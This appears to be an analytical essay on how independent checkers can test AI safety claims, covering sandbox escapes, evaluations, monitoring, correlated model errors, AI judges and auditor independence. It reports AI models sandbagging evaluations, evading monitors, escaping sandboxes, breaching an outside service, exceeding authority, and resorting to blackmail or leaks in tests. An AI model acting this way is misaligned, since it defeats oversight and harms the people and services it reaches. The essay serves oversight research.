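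A model could also find a gap and not report it. According to News Anyway, OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra found that the model can deliberately underperform in evaluations without detection in adversarial settings. Those settings were designed to see what Astra could conceal, so the result does not mean that it has hidden a gap. But when a developer says that its strongest model found nothing, there may have been nothing to find, or the model may not have revealed what it found.

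A developer could check this by planting gaps of its own. If the agents found 19 of 20 planted gaps, their failure to find any others would be reasonable evidence that no similar gaps remained. If they found only five, it would be weak evidence. The planted gaps would have to resemble real ones and vary in difficulty, and the agents should not be able to tell which ones the developer had planted.

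OpenAI's record shows why a round of testing should not be treated as proof that containment will hold. By 18 August, the company had paused some training for two weeks while it strengthened its research environments and tested them with attacks. On 20 September, a model in training found a remaining weakness and gained limited access to the internet. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* that OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days.

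### What outside replication would add

An outsider who reran OpenAI's agents in OpenAI's sandbox would mostly confirm that the company had reported its result correctly. A more useful replication would change the parts of the first test that might have been wrong. The outsider could use another company's model, plant gaps that OpenAI does not know about, and set its own definition of an escape. It could also check network records for signs of escape instead of relying on the agents' reports.

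METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, did a similar review of OpenAI's monitoring, each sending one researcher into the company between 21 July and 11 August. They found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, and a possible way for OpenAI's coding agents to act with their users' full permissions, according to the Reuters article *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* in The Straits Times.

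Two researchers took three weeks to find these flaws in a system that OpenAI was relying on to catch misbehaviour. They assessed the 21 July version, before OpenAI had finished expanding the system, so their results do not describe the later version. OpenAI said it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards. METR and Redwood had not verified the patches, so although the public can be fairly confident that the flaws existed, it has only OpenAI's word that they are gone.

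OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary that the company could redact. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, for a longer programme of evaluations inside the company.

### Why good behaviour in tests may mislead

Many safety claims about AI models assert that something is absent, such as a hidden objective. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that no behavioural test, however carefully designed, can verify such claims. A model that hides an objective whenever it is tested produces the same results as a model that never had one.

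Suppose an approving body thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and that a model without one always passes the test. If a model with a hidden objective would pass only 20% of the time, then by Bayes' rule a pass lowers the 10% to about 2%. If a model with a hidden objective would recognise the test and always pass, the probability stays at 10% even after a thousand passes, because both kinds of model would produce the same results.

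The scope of this argument depends on how well models recognise tests. Seth and Sankarapu cite experiments in which models from several developers distinguished tests from real use, and resorted to blackmail or leaked information when their goals conflicted with their instructions. Astra can control its written reasoning better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Developers often read this reasoning, called the chain of thought, to find out whether a model has recognised a test. If a model left this out of its reasoning, developers would underestimate how often it recognises tests.

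None of this shows that a released model has a hidden objective. The conflicts in the experiments were deliberate, and a model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour. The Hugging Face agents misbehaved during a test, so recognising a test does not guarantee good behaviour. But to use good behaviour as evidence, a developer has to show that the model would have behaved differently if it were unsafe.

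Seth and Sankarapu accept behavioural tests as evidence for narrower claims, such as limits on bias or the presence of a capability. Bad results are also informative. In September OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because tests showed that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done, and more willing to exceed its authority without asking. These results gave OpenAI a good reason to cancel, though better results would have been a weaker reason to release the model.

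They call a safety claim fragile if an independent party cannot repeat the check under comparable conditions, or if the evidence does not support the claim. A fragile claim may still be true. OpenAI's claim that its replay missed only low-severity actions is fragile in the first sense, because outsiders do not have the tasks or the ratings. A claim that a sandbox has no gaps is fragile in the second sense if it is based on attacks by a model that might have held back.

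Their remedy is to add evidence from inside the model. A linear probe is a simple classifier that looks for a pattern, such as one associated with deception, in a model's internal activity. In one set of experiments they cite, probes flagged 95 to 99% of deceptive responses and 1% of honest ones. At those rates, if one response in a thousand were deceptive, only about one in eleven flagged responses would be deceptive. The researchers also knew which responses were deceptive, and a hidden objective that arose by accident in training might produce a different pattern.

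Seth and Sankarapu also cite a blind exercise in which teams with interpretability tools for examining a model's internal workings were better at uncovering a hidden objective than a team without access to data. The missing data may explain some of the difference. They acknowledge that these methods are not yet mature enough to verify the absence of a hidden objective, and that independent checkers usually lack the access to use them.

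### Do several safeguards solve the problem?

In its November account, OpenAI concludes from the Hugging Face incident that sandboxing alone is not enough for highly capable models. Its answer is to combine several layers of protection, including alignment, sandboxing and monitoring, so that if one fails, another can prevent the harm or alert staff.

The September incident is the best evidence for this approach. The sandbox failed, but the monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. In July, OpenAI had needed a week to trace the attack to its own agents. The September incident was also a real test of the monitor, because the company did not know in advance what the model would do.

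OpenAI also replayed the records of the Hugging Face attack through the expanded system. It raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents had left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, which suggests that staff would have had plenty of time to intervene. But OpenAI built the system after studying the attack, so the replay is weaker evidence than the September alert. A faster agent would also leave less time. The procedure OpenAI described in August allows up to 30 minutes between detection and an alert, then another 30 minutes for staff to rule out a false alarm before they pause the activity. Together, these steps could take an hour, about as long as the long-running model needed to find its way out of a sandbox.

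Like the hypothetical operator's two barriers, the layers provide their full protection only if they fail independently. AI agents make that doubtful, because the same model that looks for gaps in the sandbox can also try to deceive the monitor. According to its system card, Astra could sometimes evade internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out sabotage. A single decision by the developer can also remove several layers. In July, OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test and had not extended its monitoring to all such runs, so containment depended mostly on the sandbox.

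Attempts to stop an agent can also fail. OpenAI says it can now halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, through a control built into the systems that run its models. David Robinson, who led safety transparency work at OpenAI before leaving, cited an earlier incident in which a "kill switch" failed to stop an agent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken*. He argued that AI developers work with far less redundancy and rigour than the nuclear and aviation industries. OpenAI's claim would be more convincing with a record of how often it had tried the control and how often the control had worked.

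In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, Mowshowitz objects to the approach itself. He supports monitoring as an extra defence, but thinks that a model that keeps trying to get round its restrictions has a fault that monitoring does not fix. He thinks that if developers patch each incident and continue, the attempts will go on and the models will get better at them. OpenAI could reply that it also requires stronger evidence of alignment throughout training, and that it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra when the evidence was poor. But that evidence comes largely from behavioural tests, so the argument about hidden objectives applies most strongly to the safeguard meant to address his objection.

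An approving body could ask for a test of the containment layers together. An agent would try to leave the sandbox without triggering the monitor, while staff who did not know when the test would happen responded as they would on an ordinary night. The test would capture joint failures that separate tests miss, and the developer would have to report how far the agent got before someone stopped it.

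## Who or what counts as an independent check?

Being outside OpenAI helped METR and Redwood Research find flaws in a monitoring system that OpenAI was relying on. But an outside checker can still depend on the company for income or data, or may see the company's answer first and be swayed by it. An approving body that asks for an independent check has to say which kinds of dependence it rules out.

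Independence of interest means the checker neither gains nor loses from the approving body's decision on the claim. Independence of method means the checker uses different data, models and assumptions, so a mistake in the original work will not automatically reappear in the check. Independence of judgement means the checker forms a view before seeing the AI system's answer.

A check can be independent in one of these ways without the others. A university laboratory with no stake in the plant has independence of interest, but if it reruns the hypothetical operator's model, it will repeat the model's mistake about the inner door. The operator's own engineers could expose that mistake by releasing material with the door open, but they work for the party that wants approval. An inspector with no stake and full test records may still read those records differently after hearing that the answer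 is 99%.

### A person who reads the output

The simplest check is to have a qualified person read what the AI system produced. Automation bias, which Guerra and Khlaaf fear in licensing reviews, makes this check weaker than it looks. Stein's *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (2026), a paper for the PSAM conference on probabilistic safety assessment, applies research on this bias to nuclear regulators and describes two types of error. Reviewers make errors of omission when they overlook a problem because the system did not flag it, and errors of commission when they follow a wrong output despite evidence against it.

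Suppose an inspector uses an AI tool to screen the hypothetical application. The inspector makes an error of omission if they never ask about the door because the tool did not mention that every test took place with it closed. They make an error of commission if they accept the tool's report that the tests covered large releases, although the test log lists only small ones.

The best measurements come from medicine. In one randomised study that Stein cites, clinicians in 13 US states diagnosed patients from written case descriptions. Help from an accurate AI model raised their accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, while help from a systematically biased model lowered it by 11.3 points. When the biased model also explained its answers, accuracy was still 9.1 points below baseline, which was not a statistically significant improvement. If these effects held elsewhere, an AI aid would do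 more harm than good once it was biased in more than about 20 to 28% of cases. A much better aid would help on average, but it would still make its users less accurate in the cases where it was wrong, and those are the cases a safety check is meant to catch.

In another experiment, junior doctors read heart traces with a deliberately inaccurate system, and their accuracy fell from 57% to 48%. Across several studies, clinicians replaced a correct answer with an incorrect one after automated advice in 6 to 11% of cases. Forming an independent judgement first did not fully protect these clinicians. Pilots in a flight simulator shut down an engine because of a false automated alert, although they had said beforehand that they would not.

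Nuclear reviewers have months instead of seconds, they write down their reasons, and several people read the same file. Stein accepts that these conditions help, and that there is little direct evidence about AI in nuclear review because regulators have barely begun to use it. But extra reviewers may help less than one would expect. In one experiment, teams were no better than individuals at noticing irregularities that the automation had failed to flag. Each team member can assume that somebody else has checked.

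People may also check an AI system's output less carefully the longer they use it. Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA, tried out its rules on seven AI products in a programme called the AI Airlock. One of them, TORTUS, writes up conversations between doctors and patients, and achieved a precision score of 0.989 in real use. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) concludes that users may scrutinise a device less as they become familiar with it and find it accurate, so a regulator should not treat human oversight as a fixed safety control. This conclusion rests on remarks by workshop delegates, and nobody measured whether doctors read the notes less closely over time.

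If the remarks are right, a more accurate tool may not lead to a more accurate final record. A tool might make 100 errors in 1,000 notes, and a careful reader might catch 90 of them. A better version might make only 11 errors, but if the reader has learned to skim and catches one, ten errors remain in both cases.

Workshop participants considered review time and the extent of users' edits as possible signs of fading attention. Both are indirect, because an expert may review a good draft quickly and change nothing. Stein suggests measuring attention more directly by inserting errors on purpose, much like planting gaps in a sandbox, and seeing whether reviewers catch a smaller share of them over the years.

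Stein also recommends that a qualified person assess each safety-significant question before seeing the AI's answer. He would limit this to questions where an undetected error would be serious enough to justify the extra work. The clinicians who abandoned correct answers show that this is not a complete remedy, but a written first assessment lets others see what the reviewer changed and ask why.

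The order of work also affects how to interpret the evidence for AIM-NASH, the tool that scores liver biopsies. Some of the consistency that EMA's committee found could come from pathologists adopting the tool's score. Having some pathologists score the image before seeing the tool's score would show how much of the consistency comes from this.

### A second AI system

A second AI system can read a 500-page safety file without the lapses in attention that boredom causes in people, and it can work without seeing the first system's answer. It is less clear that its method is independent, because it may make the same mistakes as the first system and therefore approve them.

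Software engineers faced the problem of checks that fail together long before language models. In N-version programming, which The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) dates to 1978, several programmers separately write the same program from one specification, and the system uses the answer that most versions give. If three versions each fail independently on 1% of inputs, two or more will fail together on about 0.03% of inputs. If all three instead share half their failures, two or more will fail together on about 0.5% of inputs, or about 17 times as often.

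*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports the 27-program experiment that Butler and Finelli cite. The experiment found that a model based on independence "has to be rejected at the 99% confidence level", as Ganssle quotes on his engineering blog. Knight and Leveson limited this result to the particular problem they had set. Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson published a rebuttal, *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

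A later experiment with 20 programs gave a more favourable result. *Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability* reports that fewer than 12% of the 61 faults showed any positive correlation between versions, and that ordinary testing would have caught most of the shared ones. Only two of the shared faults were hard to find, and both came from ambiguities in the specification. Using separate programmers can't correct a mistake in the specification they all work from. Similarly, two models of the hypothetical barrier will match on the door if both use the operator's statement that it is always closed.

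The Shape of Code reports that people are again experimenting with many versions of the same program, because language models have made programs much cheaper to write. Whether the extra versions help depends on how alike the models' mistakes are.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes, using two large sets of multiple-choice results. The first contained 71 models' answers to about 14,000 questions. When two of these models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. The second set covered 349 models and about 12,000 questions, most with ten options. In that set, the models agreed on 42% of their joint mistakes, compared with 13% for random picks.

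Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture had more mistakes in common. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two.

Random picking is a weak baseline, since some wrong answers are more plausible than others and would mislead people too. But the reason for a shared mistake matters little to an approving body that treats agreement between two systems as confirmation. Suppose the first system gets 100 questions wrong and the second also gets 50 of those wrong. If they agree on 60% of their joint mistakes, the second system will match 30 of the first one's errors. If they picked at random among three wrong answers, it would match about 17.

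Developers also use models as judges that mark the work of other models. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether judges favour models that resemble them. Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right, so a fair measure of similarity has to allow for that. The basic formula, which Goel and colleagues built on, is:

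similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two independent models that are each 90% accurate should both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so their expected agreement is 82%. If they actually agree on 91%, they exceed that by 9 percentage points out of a possible 18, so their similarity is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined the formula to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement and to use the probability each model assigns to each answer.

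Nine judges then marked the free-text answers of 39 models without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models that were more similar to them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Accuracy explains part of this, because capable judges tend to resemble other capable models, which also deserve better marks. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, the judge Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its small relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, but in a multiple-choice test with an answer key, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

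Kim and colleagues found a related bias in models used as judges. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially related ones, because they marked shared mistakes as correct. They underrated more accurate models because they marked right answers as wrong on questions they would have answered incorrectly themselves. A developer that uses last year's model to judge this year's could therefore get a misleading result, even if the judge applies the same standard to every answer.

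Both papers date from the first half of 2025, so they do not cover current models. Both found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, which is some reason to expect that the problem has grown. The multiple-choice questions they used are also very different from safety files, and neither study measured whether two models overlook the same gap in a safety argument.

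### When a second model still helps

A second model is more useful for finding mistakes than for confirming that there are none. In the Idaho test, only Microsoft's tool gave the false leak rate, so comparing its draft with those from Claude and ChatGPT would have prompted someone to recheck the design document. The error was probably a slip by one tool, and comparing different models is a good way to catch such slips.

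A second model's agreement is worth less the more likely that model is to share the first model's flaw. The approving body in the earlier example sees a 10% chance that the operator's model is flawed. This calculation assumes that a second model always agrees with the first when the first is sound. If the second model would share a flaw only 10% of the time, its agreement lowers that chance to about 1%. If it would share the flaw 80% of the time, its agreement lowers the chance only to about 8%.

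An applicant can make shared errors less likely by choosing a second model that differs from the first in ways relevant to the question. For the barrier, a conventional airflow simulation built on written equations would be a better check on a model that learned from examples than a second such model would. Goel and colleagues found a similar advantage in training. Across 12 pairs of models, a strong model learned more from a weak model's answers on tasks where the two differed more.

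Kim and colleagues recommend measuring each pairing of model and judge against known correct answers. An approving body could ask the applicant to do the same by giving the second model old safety files with known errors and reporting how many errors it found that the first model had missed.

### The developer's own model as the rater

A developer's model has the weakest claim to independence when it rates work done by the same developer's models. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026, estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude carries out. Its scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. At AL4, Claude "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude had reached AL4 for 26% of the work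 in August, up from less than 1% in February.

Anthropic notes that its own models made the ratings, and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledged the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work. The ratings are not independent of Anthropic's interests, because it sells Claude and a high figure advertises it, although the company published the index partly as a warning about the pace of development. The method is not independent either. If Claude tends to miss a certain flaw in its own work, it may also miss that flaw when judging whether the work was complete.

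A constant bias in Claude's ratings could make the 26% wrong without explaining the rise from less than 1%. The rise would be open to doubt if a different rater, such as a newer Claude model, had made the August ratings. Anthropic could test for both problems by having outsiders rate a random sample of the same tasks before seeing Claude's ratings.

Automatic logs can also help check a model's output. In a study of its programming tool Claude Code, Anthropic had a model classify what users were doing in each session and compared the results with such logs. The logs showed code changes in more than 90% of the sessions that the model had labelled as creating or modifying code. Anthropic owns both the model and the logs, so the comparison doesn't protect against a company that wants a certain answer. But a model's misreading of a conversation doesn't affect a log of changed lines. The log doesn't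 show whether Claude or the user led the work, so the index needs a different comparison.

Anthropic published monitoring figures with the index. In August, an online monitor blocked over 20,000 of the more than one billion decisions made by the company's AI agents, or about 0.002%. Another system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 go to a person. Both counts omit any misbehaviour that the monitors did not recognise, so neither gives a rate of misbehaviour. The human reviewers are also exposed to errors of omission, because the system selects the one in 2,000 flagged transcripts that they see.

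Replacing the model with the developer's own staff would not remove the conflict of interest. Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 could not replace an entry-level researcher rested mainly on its survey of 16 employees. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* questions this evidence, citing METR's own research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers from such surveys. METR also objects that Anthropic's argument missed the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it completely.

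### An outside auditor whom the applicant pays

An outside auditor can take its own measurements and form its own view, but it may still depend on the applicant for its fee. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, those with high pollution potential have had to hire an auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollution and reports to the state regulator.

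Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, although the rules for auditors looked strict. Auditors needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for false reports. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit. For most plants, this was less than it would have cost to take all the measurements, and some auditors were evidently not taking them.

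Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with 473 plants. Half of them, chosen at random, entered a new system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee that covered the cost of measuring and a modest profit.
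- A technical agency repeated a random 20% of the readings at the same places, usually within a few weeks and without warning. Duflo and colleagues call these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the back-checks.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they looked plausible and drew little attention. Duflo and colleagues note in a summary of the research that auditors reported 7% of plants over the limit for particulate matter, a harmful air pollutant, when the true share was 59%. The new system cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. The plants responded by reducing their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants.

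Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully at the plants where the new rules applied. Because these were the same people, the difference came from the terms of the job rather than their skill or character.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes together, so they cannot tell from the experiment how much each one contributed. They do have non-experimental evidence that paying auditors for accuracy helped. They caution that the results may not apply to other industries or countries. The experiment does show that certificates, rotation and the threat of disqualification had not been enough in Gujarat while plants still picked and paid their auditors.

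An approving body could use the same design for the hypothetical barrier. It would charge the operator a fee, choose a testing laboratory at random from a list, and pay it a flat rate to carry out its own physical releases. To add independence of judgement, it would not tell the laboratory that the operator's model projects 99%. It would also have another team repeat a fifth of the tests without warning. If the laboratory falsified ten results, the other team would have about an 89% chance of repeating at least one of them.

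### Who pays the evaluators of AI models?

AI evaluators work under some of the conditions that Duflo and colleagues removed. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that staff from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company as evaluators, with access similar to an employee's. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that Accenture also has a business relationship with another part of Anthropic to promote the use of its AI tools. Neither company's press release addressed the possible conflict of interest. An evaluator in this position could lose business elsewhere in the company by giving an unwelcome report, even if its evaluation fee were guaranteed.

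Evaluators that refuse payment from developers can still depend on them and have conflicts of interest. METR says that it takes no payment from AI companies or their employees apart from free use of their products. It disclosed that this free use and its work with unreleased models give it an incentive to stay on good terms with the companies. It also disclosed that it shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and that some people on the project in question had close personal relationships with such staff. These disclosures do not show that METR softened any finding, and its criticism of the 16-person survey suggests that it is willing to disagree.

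A developer can also pressure an evaluator without offering or withholding money. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI to evaluate GPT-6 Astra over five business days before its release. It reduced the scope of its work to fit, but received only four. A voluntary standard for evaluators says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". An AI developer that dislikes an evaluator can invite someone else next time, just as a plant in Gujarat could replace an auditor it disliked.

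Avoiding every tie would be difficult because the field has only a few dozen organisations worldwide. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of Adelard, says that people with enough expertise have probably had contact with the companies during their careers. An approving body may have to choose between an evaluator who understands the model and one who has never met its developers. It can accept past contact more easily than current ties, such as shares in the company or a contract up for renewal after the report.

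*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that developers pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. The suggested contribution is 0.05% of a company's capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million for each of the largest developers at the time. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, and assessors would rotate to a different company after a set period. Assessors would also have a protected channel for reporting interference.

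Under the plan, a central fund would pay the checkers and someone other than the developer would select them, which matches two of the changes in Gujarat. The plan depends on who runs the fund, because developers would supply most of its money and could threaten to leave if membership were voluntary. Plants in Gujarat could not leave, because the regulator could close any plant that failed to submit an audit.

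The fund would also need something like the back-checks. A second team can check a pollution reading within weeks by measuring the same physical quantity, but two competent evaluators may get different results from the same AI model because they use different prompts or tools. A back-check on an AI evaluation would therefore have to start from the first evaluator's saved prompts, settings and scoring rules, to see whether the reported result was real. The second evaluator could then run its own tests to see whether the conclusion held up under another method. Both steps require access to the same version of the model, which only the developer can currently grant.

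## What must an independent checker be able to see and do?

Suppose the hypothetical application has five faults that the operator does not mention. The operator ran all 100 physical tests with the inner door closed, although staff sometimes leave it open. The tests used only small releases and covered only ten scenarios, each repeated ten times. The operator left out five further tests in which a sensor failed, and it adjusted its model until the model reproduced the other 100. A competent checker with no stake in the plant could miss all five faults if the operator showed it too little.

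### From the file to the building

A checker who has only the application can still examine its reasoning, and would notice that the 99% has no confidence interval and that nothing connects the simulated releases to real ones. Reading can be enough to reject a claim. In a review of this kind, which also criticized Anthropic's staff survey, METR (2026) found that the company's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its conclusion on automated research. The reviewers had a little more than the public did: five passages that Anthropic removed from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

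A checker who only reads what the operator provides cannot find what the operator left out. The checker could ask whether the door was closed and whether any tests are missing, but would have only the operator's word for the answers.

If the checker can also query the model, it can look for odd behaviour. A model that gives the same answer for releases of 50 and 500 grams probably does not distinguish between them. If the model has no input for the door's position, it cannot account for an open door. These warnings are useful and take little effort to obtain, but they do not show whether any particular answer is right or how the operator ran its tests. The checker also cannot be sure that it is querying the model that produced the 99%.

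An independent checker needs enough time to query a system, as well as permission. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its public release.

Raw logs and test data let the checker do its own counting. The test log would show the size of each release, the ten repeated scenarios and, if somebody recorded the door's position, that the door was closed. The dates might also show that the operator changed its model after the tests. But a checker who receives a folder of 100 records may not realise that there were once 105, unless the numbering has gaps or the checker can read the sensors' memory. Somebody also has to examine the records. Anthropic held the records of its three breaches for months before anyone found the breaches.

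A checker with the training records could tell whether the operator used the 100 tests to adjust its model, and would see that the model was never trained on data from a large release. Access to the model's internals helps most when the model is simple. A logistic regression is a short list of weights, so the checker can see which inputs affect the answer. A large neural network has billions of weights, and the methods for interpreting them are still immature. However well the checker understood the model, its internals would not show how often staff leave the door open.

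To learn that, the checker has to visit the building and talk to its staff. A technician might explain that the door stays open during deliveries, or the checker might see the wedge that holds it. The technician may also remember the five tests that never reached the file. Technicians are less likely to mention these things with a manager in the room, and staff can put the wedge away before an announced visit. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, METR proposed in October that AI developers allow private interviews with their staff.

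None of this access would show how the barrier handles a large release, because nobody has tried one.

### Repeating the operator's work and going beyond it

With the data and the software, a checker can rerun the analysis from the raw records and catch slips and selective counting. For example, putting the five excluded tests back could lower the measured rate to 94.3%. A rerun takes less work than new tests, but it relies on the same assumptions as the original analysis, so it would not reveal the mistake about the door.

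Tests that the operator has not seen are harder to pass by adjusting the model. The operator first locks the model. The checker then chooses new conditions, collects the model's predictions, and carries out the releases. Suppose the checker makes 20 large releases, the model predicts a 99% chance of containment for each, and three escape. If the predictions were right, three or more escapes would happen only about once in a thousand such series, so the checker would have good reason to reject the projection for large releases. If none of the 20 escaped, the checker could conclude with 95% confidence only that the barrier contains at least 86% of large releases.

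AI developers face a version of this check when an evaluator tests their model with private questions. The developer usually hosts the model and can record the questions, so the evaluator may not be able to reuse them on the next model.

A checker who controls the model's inputs can also change one assumption at a time and see how much the result changes. For example, leaving the door open in 2% of the simulated releases would lower the projected containment rate to about 97%. The approving body would learn that the operator's claim depends on staff closing the door, and could ask for a door alarm.

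A checker who changes assumptions one at a time can miss problems that arise only when two things go wrong together. For example, a worn seal might leak only when the fans are off, so changing either condition alone would show almost no effect. Ten true-or-false assumptions allow ten single changes but 1,024 combinations. A fast simulation can run all the combinations, but it covers only the assumptions that somebody thought to list.

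In a physical challenge test, the checker releases a harmless tracer, such as a fluorescent powder, inside the barrier without warning and looks for it outside with its own instruments. The door is in whatever position staff left it, so the test covers their habits as well as the walls. It can also find a gap that nobody included in the model. However, the test interrupts work, the tracer may not move through air as the hazardous material does, and the checker can make only a limited number of releases.

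### Correcting an AI grader by hand

Sometimes a developer runs plenty of tests, but they produce too many records for people to read. Suppose an AI agent attacks a sandbox in 10,000 runs, and an AI grader reads the logs and marks 1% of the runs as breaches. The containment success rate appears to be 99%.

An independent checker draws 500 of the 10,000 runs at random and reads their logs without seeing the grader's marks. It finds five breaches that the grader missed and no false alarms. The correction is simple:

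corrected breach rate = grader's rate on all runs + (missed breaches − false alarms) / runs checked by hand

This gives a breach rate of 1% + 5/500 = 2%, so the containment success rate is about 98%, and the grader caught only about half of the breaches. Statisticians call the general approach prediction-powered inference. It uses a model's predictions for all the cases and corrects for their average error, which it estimates from a smaller random sample where the correct answers are known.

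The grader marked all 10,000 runs, so its own rate has no sampling error for that set. The uncertainty comes from the 500 hand-checks, which give the 1% correction a standard error of √(0.01 × 0.99 / 500), or about 0.44 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the corrected rate is 1.96 standard errors either way, or roughly 1.1% to 2.9%.

This interval is crude because the usual formula works poorly with only five missed breaches. The exact Clopper-Pearson method gives an interval of about 1.3% to 3.3% instead. If the approving body had set a limit of 3%, the developer would pass with one method and fail with the other, so the body should name the method before it sees the result.

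The grader's marks still help by narrowing the interval. If the random sample also contained five breaches that the grader had caught, the hand-checks alone would give ten breaches in 500 runs, which is also 2% but with a wider interval of about 0.8% to 3.2%.

The finding of no false alarms is weak, because a random sample of 500 would contain only about five runs that the grader had marked as breaches. Five correct marks are compatible with a false-alarm share of up to 45%. The checker could solve this by reading all 100 marked runs and spending the rest of its time on a random sample of the other 9,900. To halve the width of the interval, the checker would have to read about 2,000 runs instead of 500.

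The correction works only if the checker draws the sample itself from a complete list of runs, because a developer who chose the 500 runs could leave out the difficult ones. Reading only the runs the grader flagged, as Anthropic's reviewers do with transcripts, would not reveal cases the grader missed. The checker must also be able to recognise a breach from the log, because if the agent erased its traces, the grader and the checker would both count the run as a success.

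To correct the model's estimated failure rate, the hypothetical operator would have to repeat some of its simulated releases physically. A checker who read 500 of the simulations by hand would only see the model's own calculations again. If the operator physically repeated 100 at random, and three releases escaped after the model had predicted that the barrier would contain them, the corrected failure rate would be about 4% instead of 1%.

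### The four AI Assurance Levels

An approving body that reads "independently audited" needs to know which of these checks the auditor could make. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how much confidence an audit of a frontier AI company supports. Higher levels require more access and more time, and rely less on what the company tells the auditor.

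| Level | Length | Access | What the audit can still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off; some internal information | Differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate assurance | Months | Part of the model's internals; samples of logs and training data; past incidents; staff interviews | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
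| AAL-3, high assurance | Several years | Full internals of all models; training data; internal messages about safety; a right to examine anything | Collusion, or deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high assurance | Continuous | Records that reveal tampering; checks on computer hardware; inspections at short notice | Entirely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year |

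At AAL-1, the auditor takes most of the company's statements at face value. A typical conclusion would cover only one model and one short search, for example that three weeks of queries produced no evidence that the model can reliably help with novel cyberattacks.

At AAL-2, the auditor relies mainly on evidence it gathered itself. It reruns a sample of the company's evaluations, which can expose cherry-picked results. It also compares statistical patterns in the outputs to confirm that the company deployed the same model it audited. It still assumes that its samples are representative and that nobody is actively deceiving it.

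AAL-3 removes the need for most of that trust. Several auditors work with the company for years and can follow major decisions as they happen, and someone other than the company must pay them. AAL-4 is meant to hold up against a well-funded party that is trying to cheat. Brundage and colleagues envision uses such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China.

At the hypothetical plant, an AAL-1 audit might show that the model does not account for the door. An AAL-2 audit would probably find that the tests used only small releases. But if the operator had deleted the five excluded tests, a sample of the remaining files would not reveal them. An AAL-3 auditor, who could examine any system, might recover the deleted tests from the sensors or hear about them from a technician. At AAL-4, the sensors would write to a record that nobody could alter unnoticed, and the auditor would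 also check the sensors.

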